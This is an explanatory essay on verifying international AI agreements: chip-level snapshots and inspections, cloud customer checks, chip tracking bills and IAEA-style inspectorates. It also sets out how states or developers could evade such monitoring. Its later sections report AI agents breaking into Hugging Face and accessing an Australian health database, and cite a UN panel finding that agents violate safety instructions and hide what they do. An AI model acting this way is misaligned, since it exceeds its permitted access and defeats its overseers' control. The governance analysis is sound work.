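Shavit, then at Harvard, asked how a government could tell that somebody had broken the rules by training a model at least as large as Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The closest parallel was uranium enrichment, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, depending on how long they run and how their operators arrange them. Likewise, a data centre training a dangerous model looks just like one training a harmless model, so inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed. Shavit's design collects this evidence on the chip, in the data centre and along the supply chain.

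A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a slice of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause training, copy that slice to the owner's storage, and compute a hash of it, a short string that practically no other data would produce. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

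An owner could also try to install firmware that records nothing. The chip would therefore have to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature, and the manufacturer would sign only versions that keep the record. Nvidia used a similar lock in 2021 to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards, then accidentally released software that lifted the limit.

In the second stage, the developer keeps a full record of each training run: the data in the order it was used, the settings, and complete copies of the weights at regular intervals. These almost completely determine the weights at any later point, so retraining from an accurate record should reproduce the slice of weights that the chip fingerprinted. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would rerun only a few stretches between saved copies and check that the results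 roughly match. They could then use the record to find out how much compute the run took, whether the data included material on hacking, and how the finished model performs on dangerous-capability tests.

The main weakness of this stage is that developers could forge their training records. Shavit borrowed the idea of rerunning short stretches from "proof of learning", a 2021 technique for proving who trained a model, which other researchers soon found ways to fool. Catching a developer that breaks a training rule is harder than proving who trained a model, because the developer knows the real record and might spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit suggested requiring developers to start every run from weights generated by a known random procedure, which would stop them from presenting one long run as several short ones. They could also log a hash of their data and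 settings before training, but this works badly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because most of the data does not exist at the start. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem.

The third stage is a directory of who owns every chip. Governments would monitor the factories and track each chip through cutting, packaging and sale, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Inspectors would then choose chips from the directory at random. They could visit the data centre, or the owner could remove the storage from the server and send the rest of the server to a neutral site. Inspectors would use the serial number to confirm that the owner still had the chip and the stored hashes to find the training records, and they might detect tampering from physical damage.

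### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip, because a single incriminating one is enough. Suppose an owner declares N chips and uses k of them in a forbidden run. If inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one that took part is about

1 − (1 − k/N)<sup>n</sup>

If an owner declares 100,000 chips and has used 1,000 of them in a violation, each randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of having been involved. The chance of catching the owner is 63% after 100 inspections, 95% after 300, and 99% after 460. The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the total. If the same 1,000 chips were among a million, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of catching the owner.

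Shavit's own calculation accounts for inspected chips that took part in a run but saved no snapshot. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or 95%, chance of holding at least one after 30 days. The next table shows how many inspections a year are needed for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, for owners with chips as fast as Nvidia's H100.

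| Size of the training run | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (Google's PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. An owner gains very little by using fewer chips for longer, since inspectors keep returning while the run continues. Detection is less reliable for runs just over the limit, because a snapshot from early in a forbidden run looks the same as one from a legal run. The 90% figure therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the permitted size. A regulator could correct for this by setting its detection threshold at half the legal limit.

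Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed to monitor chips worldwide. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

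This number is encouraging, but it grows over time if the aim is to detect the training of any model with a given capability. If training becomes six times as efficient every year, as the previous estimate for compute thresholds suggested, a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP will need one thirty-sixth of that after two years. Inspectors would then have to find the prohibited run among 36 times as many chips in permitted use, and it would take more than 8,000 of them to be as certain of detecting it.

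The formula's most important limit is that it covers only declared chips. If a country trains a model on 1,000 undeclared chips, k among the declared chips is zero, and so is the chance of detection, even if inspectors examine all 100,000 declared chips. A high calculated chance of detection therefore means little unless the directory of chip owners is nearly complete. Shavit's system would also have to exempt some declared chips, because scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot reliably distinguish from AI training.

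### Checks on cloud customers

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them, so the company that owns a data centre may not be the one training the model. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to know their customers, as banks must. A cloud company would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a certain amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would work out the threshold with the industry and adjust it over time.

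Monitoring how much computing power cloud customers use needs no new technology. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for both. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days and each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the customer can carry out at most about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The company can work this out from the bill without seeing the customer's model or data.

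Egan and Heim saw another advantage over export controls, which is that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot easily get a chip back after a sale. The sanction is quick and easy to impose, which is rare among the measures proposed in 2023. The American government also has jurisdiction over Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together provide a large share of the world's cloud computing.

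A customer can evade the checks by renting through a shell company, splitting its work among several providers so that none sees a large total, or using a cloud company in a country without such rules. Sharing records between providers would help with the first two. Developers with their own data centres, including Google and Meta, would not have to identify themselves to anyone. The Biden administration never finished its proposed rule on reporting foreign customers.

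### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Shavit's technical plan assumed that states would let inspectors in. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (April 2023) examines how often they have done so, reviewing how three types of nuclear agreement worked in practice and the politics surrounding them. Baker concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those states had successfully managed with nuclear weapons.

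The preparations are substantial, though, and include developing affordable, secure ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Baker also wanted states to build a first, incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Nuclear inspections developed similarly. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA already existed, and by 1997 it had a model agreement that gave its inspectors wider access to undeclared sites.

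Hostile states have often accepted intrusive inspections. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Shavit mentions that Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

AI chips are harder for inspectors to detect than missiles or uranium. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart point out that a lost AI chip has no notable physical attributes and looks much like any other computer from a distance. Uranium is radioactive and leaves traces that inspectors can find with a swab long after it has been moved. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards rather than count on discovering secret data centres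 later.

### Six layers of verification

Later research has looked for ways to combine verification methods, since each has weaknesses that a powerful state could exploit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Some require little or no access to the suspected country, some require its permission, and others depend on rules about the hardware. The paper also describes how a country might evade each method.

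Baker and four colleagues, including Heim, went further in July 2025 with *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divided the job into two parts. A verifying country has to confirm that the computing work a state declares is what the state says it is, and that there is no large undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. They then described six largely independent ways of doing both:

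| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips log traces of what they compute | States may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Taps on the network | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total amount of computing, while secure computers rerun parts of the declared work | Some technical problems are unsolved, and both sides must trust the computers |
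| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a confidential programme | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If three layers are independent and each has a 50% chance of catching a violation (an invented figure), the chance that all three miss it is 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5%. The chance of establishing the breach, p, is then 87.5%.

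The three layers that rely on people are less independent than the three that rely on devices. A government that threatens engineers' families can weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably hinders foreign spies as well. But a large AI project involves at least hundreds of people, and the government has to keep all of them quiet.

The network taps have attracted particular interest because technicians could fit them to existing data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design posted on an online forum, separates recording evidence from evaluating it. The taps would record the traffic between chips and commit the owner to that record. Computers with no outside connection would later examine random samples of it, which would reduce the cost and the risk of leaks. The same equipment could distinguish training a model from running one,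 or check that a data centre runs only approved models.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published in November 2026, describes three complementary approaches to verification, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These seem to correspond roughly to checks by people, computations that prove a claim, and equipment in chips and data centres. The researchers stress that governance goals first have to become concrete claims that somebody can check. An example is "we trained no model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP this year", as opposed to "our models are safe".

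The paper's joint authorship matters more than any new device it describes. Both countries would have to trust the equipment, so joint research on it is more useful than a better design from only one of them. The group writes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies.

### What is ready and what needs years

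The methods that could start soonest are the least sophisticated. Scher and Thiergart made rough estimates in November 2024 of how long each would take to prepare:

| Method | Estimated preparation |
|---|---|
| Registry of who owns each chip and where it is | Less than 1 year |
| Counting chips and checking their identities in declared data centres | Less than 1 year |
| Satellite searches for new data centres and chip factories | Less than 1 year |
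| Joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre | Less than 2 years |
| Chips that answer signals revealing their rough location | 2 to 4 years |
| Packaging that shows whether anyone has tampered with a chip | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processor in a sealed box beside an existing chip | 1 to 2 years, then about a year to manufacture and fit |
| New AI chips with equally strong security built in | 3 to 5 years |

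The estimates assume an opponent with a major state's resources and a willingness to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Some of the slower methods would be good enough against an ordinary company much sooner. Baker and colleagues reach similar conclusions about which methods will be ready first. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to need relatively little preparation, but think states could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until research has made substantial progress.

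Physical access can make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips, which inspectors could verify with existing network equipment and cameras, without seeing any code. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would hinder training across groups, because the chips have to keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights, but a finished model could still answer questions, because it sends out only text.

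In a made-up example, a group of 128 chips writes 100,000 tokens of text a second, or less than one megabyte. Inspectors cap its outside connection at one megabyte a second. To help train a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the group would have to send 200,000 megabytes for every full exchange with other groups. Each exchange would take more than two days, and a training run may need many thousands of them. The cap would hurt some legal uses, such as generating video, and it would be less effective if developers learned to train with far fewer exchanges.

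Rerunning parts of a declared workload is further off, because it needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also bases one of its schemes on such a centre, along with special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres. Researchers have described this system's parts in detail, but nobody has yet shown that two rival states would accept the same building and machines.

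Companies' own reports are available immediately but are not enough. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China rely partly on developers reporting their models' abilities, and that this does not replace outside checks. Political demand for stronger checks has grown since. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the government to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. If that work starts now, the measures could be ready for an agreement a few years away, but an agreement next spring would have to rely on registries, inspectors, cameras and informers.

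### How developers could get round it

The largest gap is the stock of chips that nobody tracks. By late 2024 millions of AI chips were in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Many lack the security features that Shavit's design requires, and governments may not be able to find them. Smuggling adds to this stock, and may have brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If those chips were used together and each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, they could carry out about 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, almost five times California's threshold for a frontier model.

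Old chips matter less as they wear out and new ones outperform them. This makes monitoring easier only if governments track the new chips, and China now makes its own. An agreement with China would have to cover Huawei's chips and the factories that produce them, because the United States and its allies cannot monitor these from their end of the supply chain.

A second weakness, shared with licences for data centres, is that a developer could split a training run between several sites, each too small for the rules to cover. Shavit's system can handle a split run if every site is in the directory, because inspectors sample chips rather than buildings. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring may need to cover even relatively small data centres if the opponent is a state. Small sites also draw less power, so satellites and electricity records are less likely to reveal them.

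Developers also now use much more compute after the main training run, both to improve models through reinforcement learning and to let finished models work longer on each problem. Most monitoring proposals focus on the main run because its size is easy to define, so they may miss a developer that takes a permitted model and makes it dangerous later. Monitoring all use of compute would close this gap but would be much harder, because inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous work from ordinary chatbot use, which runs constantly on the same chips.

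Better algorithms make monitoring harder, because a training run that needs fewer chips is easier to hide. Shavit also concedes that anyone could copy a finished model's weights undetected and run them on consumer hardware, outside the monitoring system. Monitoring therefore has to catch a forbidden run before the weights can be copied.

Monitoring computing power works best for detecting the largest training runs, near the frontier. It becomes steadily less effective at detecting the same capability later, as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach it. Monitoring can still give governments some time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. How much time depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and recent progress has been fast.

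### Privacy and sovereignty

Companies fear that inspectors will steal their trade secrets, and governments fear that they will steal military secrets. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would normally see only hashes. The owner would reveal the full record inside a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, and the cluster would report only whether the run followed the rules. Lawfare describes a similar use of cryptography, in which one country runs an agreed program on its secret data and the other can verify the result without seeing the data.

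These methods work in principle, but the purely cryptographic ones were far too slow for frontier-scale training runs when Shavit wrote. The trusted cluster avoids that problem, but each side will suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system might one day inspect a rival's models and report only its conclusions. Both countries would have to be sure that the AI inspector was honest, which nobody can yet establish by testing.

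Shavit limited the design to specialised data-centre chips to avoid surveillance of personal computers, and wrote that policing those would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Baker and colleagues likewise confine their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months. They also worry about the concentration of power, because equipment that can report on a chip might be able to switch it off as well. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, so that no single government could disable a rival's data centres.

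The sovereignty objection is harder to answer with engineering. Shavit replies, correctly, that the system is not coercive because it depends on the owner's continuous consent, much as arms-control inspections do. But this means a state can refuse an inspection or withdraw. Baker and colleagues would let others treat a refusal as a sign of guilt and perhaps as a violation itself. A government might refuse for an innocent reason, such as protecting the codes it uses for its nuclear forces, and the other side would have to decide how to respond without knowing why. Sending chips to a neutral site could prevent some of these disputes.

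Trusting the supplier is especially hard when one country designs the other's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip could track users or be shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. A published chip design would let Chinese engineers look for hidden functions, and several leading chip designers have agreed to adopt an open security component called Caliptra. But engineers still need a dependable way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

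### Laws on locating chips

Checking the location of exported AI chips is the part of this programme closest to becoming law, and among the simplest. American lawmakers want these checks mainly to stop smuggling to China. One method is to send a signal, or ping, to the chip from a server at a known place and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the reply reaches a server in Singapore within five milliseconds of the ping, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometres away.

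A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, making the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. The obvious way to cheat is to extract the secret key that identifies the chip and put it in another device in Singapore. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, but the missing replies give officials a reason to visit.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares such methods and finds a central ping system, backed by physical inspections, the most robust. The system would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but CSET thinks policymakers have given too little attention to its significant shortcomings. CSET recommends a trial period in which companies choose their own methods, after which officials could make the best one compulsory. It also recommends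 that a trusted third party run the servers and that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales.

Location checks also don't show how a chip is used. A chip in the place its export licence specifies may be training a forbidden model for a customer on another continent. Location checks support the registry that Shavit's sampling depends on, but they cannot replace the sampling or the checks on cloud customers.

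The main American bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0, according to the legislative news service Legis1. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could of course track chips. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

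The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also argues that ping-based checks do not enable government surveillance, and that America could safely approve more exports if it knew where the chips went. The surveillance argument is reasonable for a system that locates chips only to within hundreds of kilometres. Foreign buyers may still object to any American signal in their data centres, and Huawei could supply them instead.

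The bill has become looser since its introduction. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's March 2026 text gives the Department of Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, longer than the original version. The text also lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including a "periodic" audit at the buyer's site. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move chips in or out. The sampling formula's 95% likewise holds only if the owner can't guess which chips the inspectors will see.

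A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would set up a whistleblower programme at the bureau that enforces export controls, with rewards for tips about smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The programme would need no new technology.

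Congress has been trying to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include the Act and two other bills to restrict China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three chip-export bills to the final version. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December. If that text keeps the committee's wording, the Department of Commerce will decide whether exporters have to use pings or whether occasional audits are enough.

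## International scientific panels, joint laboratories and inspectorates

Even if Congress makes exporters track their chips, the results will go to American officials, and other governments will have to take their word for what they find. An international body could collect evidence that many countries trust. In July 2023 Ho and colleagues described four bodies that might make advanced AI safer, and each would contribute something different to enforcement:

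| Body | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties | What it adds to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on, and political pressure | Agreed facts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance | The UN's aviation agency, FATF and the IAEA | Keeping up with the technology and persuading states to join | Inspection |
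| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading benefits without spreading dangerous capabilities | A benefit that members can withhold |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computers and models they need for safety research | The physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER | Getting access to companies' models, and drawing researchers away from those companies | Better tests and safeguards |

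One organisation could do several of these jobs. Only the governance organisation would monitor compliance, and the group treated that monitoring as optional. In the least intrusive form, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Auditors could instead examine each country's rules, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does and as the proposed International AI Organization would. The most intrusive form is finding and inspecting large data centres. The group expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

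The governance organisation would also have to decide which AI systems to leave alone, because billions of people already use AI. It would need to revise that decision often, since a model at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available.

### Agreeing on the facts

A panel that only writes reports has no power over developers, but it can still affect enforcement. Governments that disagree about whether AI agents can escape human control are unlikely to agree on a rule against allowing it, or on whether a developer has broken that rule.

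Reaching agreement in the IPCC can take a lot of work. Its recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Government representatives review its key documents line by line, and any change they want must be consistent with the underlying science. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission on AI could simply copy this process, because there was much less research to assess, experts disagreed on basic questions, and the technology was changing quickly. They thought a less formal scientific panel with less political authority might respond better to rapid change.

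The governments at Bletchley chose something close to this. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the United Kingdom led 28 countries and the European Union in launching an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors, chaired it. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in January 2025 and had 100 expert contributors, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

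The report covered malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as dependence on a few companies. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless rules, while those that wait may be unable to prevent the harm. A second edition came out in February 2026, this time without the support of the United States.

### The UN panel

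In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel with a wider membership. The Assembly later appointed 40 experts from all regions, including two each from the United States and China and one each from Russia and Iran. They serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. UN officials cannot edit or veto the findings, an advantage over the IPCC's system. But the panel may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

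On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already violate them. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes. It found that their effectiveness is rarely measured and that evidence on it "remains thin".

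The break-in at Hugging Face happened less than two weeks later, and the panel responded on 21 September with a brief called *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In the accompanying announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that researchers had long expected a risk of losing human control if an AI system had the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that did not stop it. All three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do.

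The brief also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. An international panel could help if it received incident reports from many countries. For this brief, however, the experts relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and other published research. They had no power to question OpenAI's staff or demand its records, so they could not find out what the company had left out. The brief made no recommendations, but it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt.

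Critics have also questioned the panel's neutrality. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models. This matters because a rule can't be enforced without somebody to hold responsible. Salvaggio acknowledges that one passage of the panel's report blames design and deployment decisions for much of the harm, so the objection is to the report's general framing. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if these ties did not influence the findings, they give a government that dislikes a finding a reason to dismiss it.

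### How nuclear inspections work

Checking whether a particular developer is obeying a rule takes more than agreed facts about AI in general. In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an inspectorate like the IAEA to do this. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely systems were deployed. The founders thought tracking compute and energy use might make the inspectorate workable.

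OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the likely requirements of an international agency, and that individual countries could then impose them. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country. Smaller models would need no licence or audit. These limits would partly solve the problem of scope that Ho and colleagues described two months later.

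Under nuclear safeguards, a country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and reports changes. Inspectors then visit the sites, weigh and sample the material, and install cameras and seals. They compare the results with the country's accounts to check whether it has diverted a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

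If the numbers do not match or a country refuses access, the inspectors' findings go to the IAEA's board of 35 member states. The board can tell the country to correct the problem, and it reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The IAEA itself can do little more than withdraw its help and suspend the country's membership rights. Only the Security Council can order all countries to impose sanctions, as it did against Iran in December 2006, ten months after the board reported the country.

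An AI inspectorate could use the same steps, with declarations of chips and training runs instead of uranium. But it would have trouble defining a significant quantity. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. The inspectorate would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and its members would have to agree each time.

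### Whether the comparison holds

The most serious objection to an AI inspectorate is that it would have to concentrate on the strongest countries, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The IAEA concentrates on countries that have given up nuclear weapons. It does so because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, and because the same five countries hold vetoes in the Security Council.

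If inspectors caught an American or Chinese developer breaking the rules, its government could veto any Security Council sanctions. In the condition for compliance, p (the chance of being caught) might be close to 1, but q (the chance of being punished if caught) would be close to zero, so the expected penalty for cheating would also be close to zero. The veto can also protect a great power's friends. In 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council for secretly building a reactor. Russia and China had voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

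Safeguards have failed to stop weaker countries as well. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected nuclear waste sites. The Security Council asked it to honour its obligations but did not impose sanctions, and North Korea left the IAEA the following year. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A lack of money can also hinder inspections. According to Quartz, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, said in 2019 that the agency was struggling to keep up with inspections because of budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology.

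Defenders of an AI inspectorate can answer that an agreement between great powers does not need the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites without an international judge, and each could stop complying if the other cheated. An AI inspectorate could report to the United States and China and leave the response to them. Ho and colleagues also suggested that states could impose import restrictions after a failed inspection, or make access to AI or computing conditional on taking part. Inspection can therefore be useful without a Security Council sanction, but only if both powers want the agreement to last.

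Treaties bind states, but they already give inspectors access to commercial sites, so the fact that private companies lead in AI is a weaker objection. Nuclear inspectors visit commercial power stations, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited private chemical plants thousands of times. In both cases the government signs the treaty and then makes its companies admit the inspectors. The government needs a domestic law to do this, and the United States has no such law for AI developers.

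Inspectors could also leak secrets. In 1999, newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for spying. A spy who copied a model's weights could run the model at once, whereas someone who stole a centrifuge design would still have to build the centrifuge. Ho and colleagues replied that security procedures could partly protect secrets, and that automated monitoring, perhaps by AI, might allow close checks on large training runs without revealing secrets. Countries under nuclear safeguards may also reject individual inspectors. Better technology could eventually answer much of the objection about leaks, but countries would still have their veto.

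### Inspection without consent

No international body currently has the right to inspect an AI developer without its consent. The UN panel depends on published evidence, and the national testing institutes in the international network mostly depend on developers' cooperation. METR enters companies by invitation. The European Commission comes closest to having such a right, because it can demand access to a model sold in the European Union and fine the developer for refusing. This power comes from the EU's member states and would not let European officials enter a data centre in Texas.

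Nuclear inspectors need consent too, but countries give it in advance when they sign a safeguards agreement, so a later refusal is evidence of a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper, because any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The other member may not refuse, although it can hide unrelated secrets, and a three-quarters majority of the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection. No country used this right in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a government would embarrass itself if it accused a rival and inspectors found nothing.

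The Security Council can order inspections even in a country that has not agreed to them, as it did in Iraq in 1991 after the Gulf War. It could not order them in the United States or China, because each has a veto. Governments that want to inspect the leading developers therefore have to persuade both countries to agree.

Countries affected by AI accidents have noticed the lack of such a right. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that on 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia could investigate its own computers but needed OpenAI or American officials to explain what had happened on the company's side.

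### Access as a reward

The Frontier AI Collaborative could give states a reason to accept inspections. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds uranium for power stations whose normal supply fails, but sells only to countries that have a safeguards agreement and are in good standing. The Collaborative could similarly reserve its AI for countries that adopted strict safety rules or limited their military use of AI. Ho and colleagues called this use of the Collaborative speculative.

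The threat of losing access to the Collaborative's models would work best on countries without strong AI companies of their own, though free models weaken it even there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 5 from lax rules and that access to the Collaborative's best model is worth 12. Losing that access would deter the country if it had no alternative. But if it can download a free model worth 9, it loses only 3, which is less than it gains from lax rules. The United States and China would lose even less, because they already have the best models.

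The Collaborative would also face a dilemma over security, because sharing powerful general-purpose models more widely would make theft or misuse more likely. Ho and colleagues thought it might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. The Collaborative could also use its models to repair weaknesses in important infrastructure and to study threats before they spread, which would help its members even if one of them cheated.

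Access alone does not guarantee much benefit. The UN panel describes machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A hospital there needs an account with a developer, a model adapted to its language, and staff who can check it. Because of such obstacles, Ho and colleagues questioned whether a Collaborative would help poor countries more than other kinds of aid.

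Governments have not created such a body, though parts of the idea have been put into practice. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France and several partners launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with initial commitments of $400 million. Countries can benefit from its work without accepting inspections, so it adds little to enforcement.

### A joint laboratory for safety research

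The AI Safety Project would do research that companies may neglect because its benefits go to everyone. An inspectorate would need this research, since nobody yet has a settled way to test whether a model might undermine human control. Ho and colleagues imagined leading experts working together with exceptional computing resources. They did not propose giving the project a monopoly on training frontier models, an idea that belongs with treaties to cap or pause such training.

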